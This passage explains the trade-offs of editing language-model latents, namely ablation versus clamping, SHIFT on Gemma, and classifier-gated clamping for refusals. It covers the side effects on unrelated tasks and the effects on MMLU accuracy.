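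Removing even a complete set of latents can harm wanted behaviour that also uses them. SHIFT could repair this damage in Gemma by retraining a small linear classifier, but a chat model has no separate classifier to retrain. The closest equivalent is fine-tuning that also protects good behaviour, as in the robot study. In that study, leaving out the part of the training that raised success-related latents lowered the average rate of completion without hallucination from 52.2% to 48.3%.

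It also matters which tokens an edit changes. Ablating a latent changes nothing on tokens where it is inactive, so SHIFT left most of each activation unchanged. Clamping a latent to a high value instead makes the largest edits where the latent is inactive, including in text unrelated to the behaviour, such as a mathematics problem.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest clamping only when a separate classifier flags the prompt. If the classifier flagged 5% of ordinary questions, the average drop in MMLU accuracy at a clamp of 10 would shrink from about 10 percentage points to 0.5. But clamping would not stop harmful requests that the classifier missed, and the developer could answer those it caught with confidence with a standard refusal, without editing any latents. The researchers give borderline prompts, where the classifier is uncertain, as one example of where clamping could be used.
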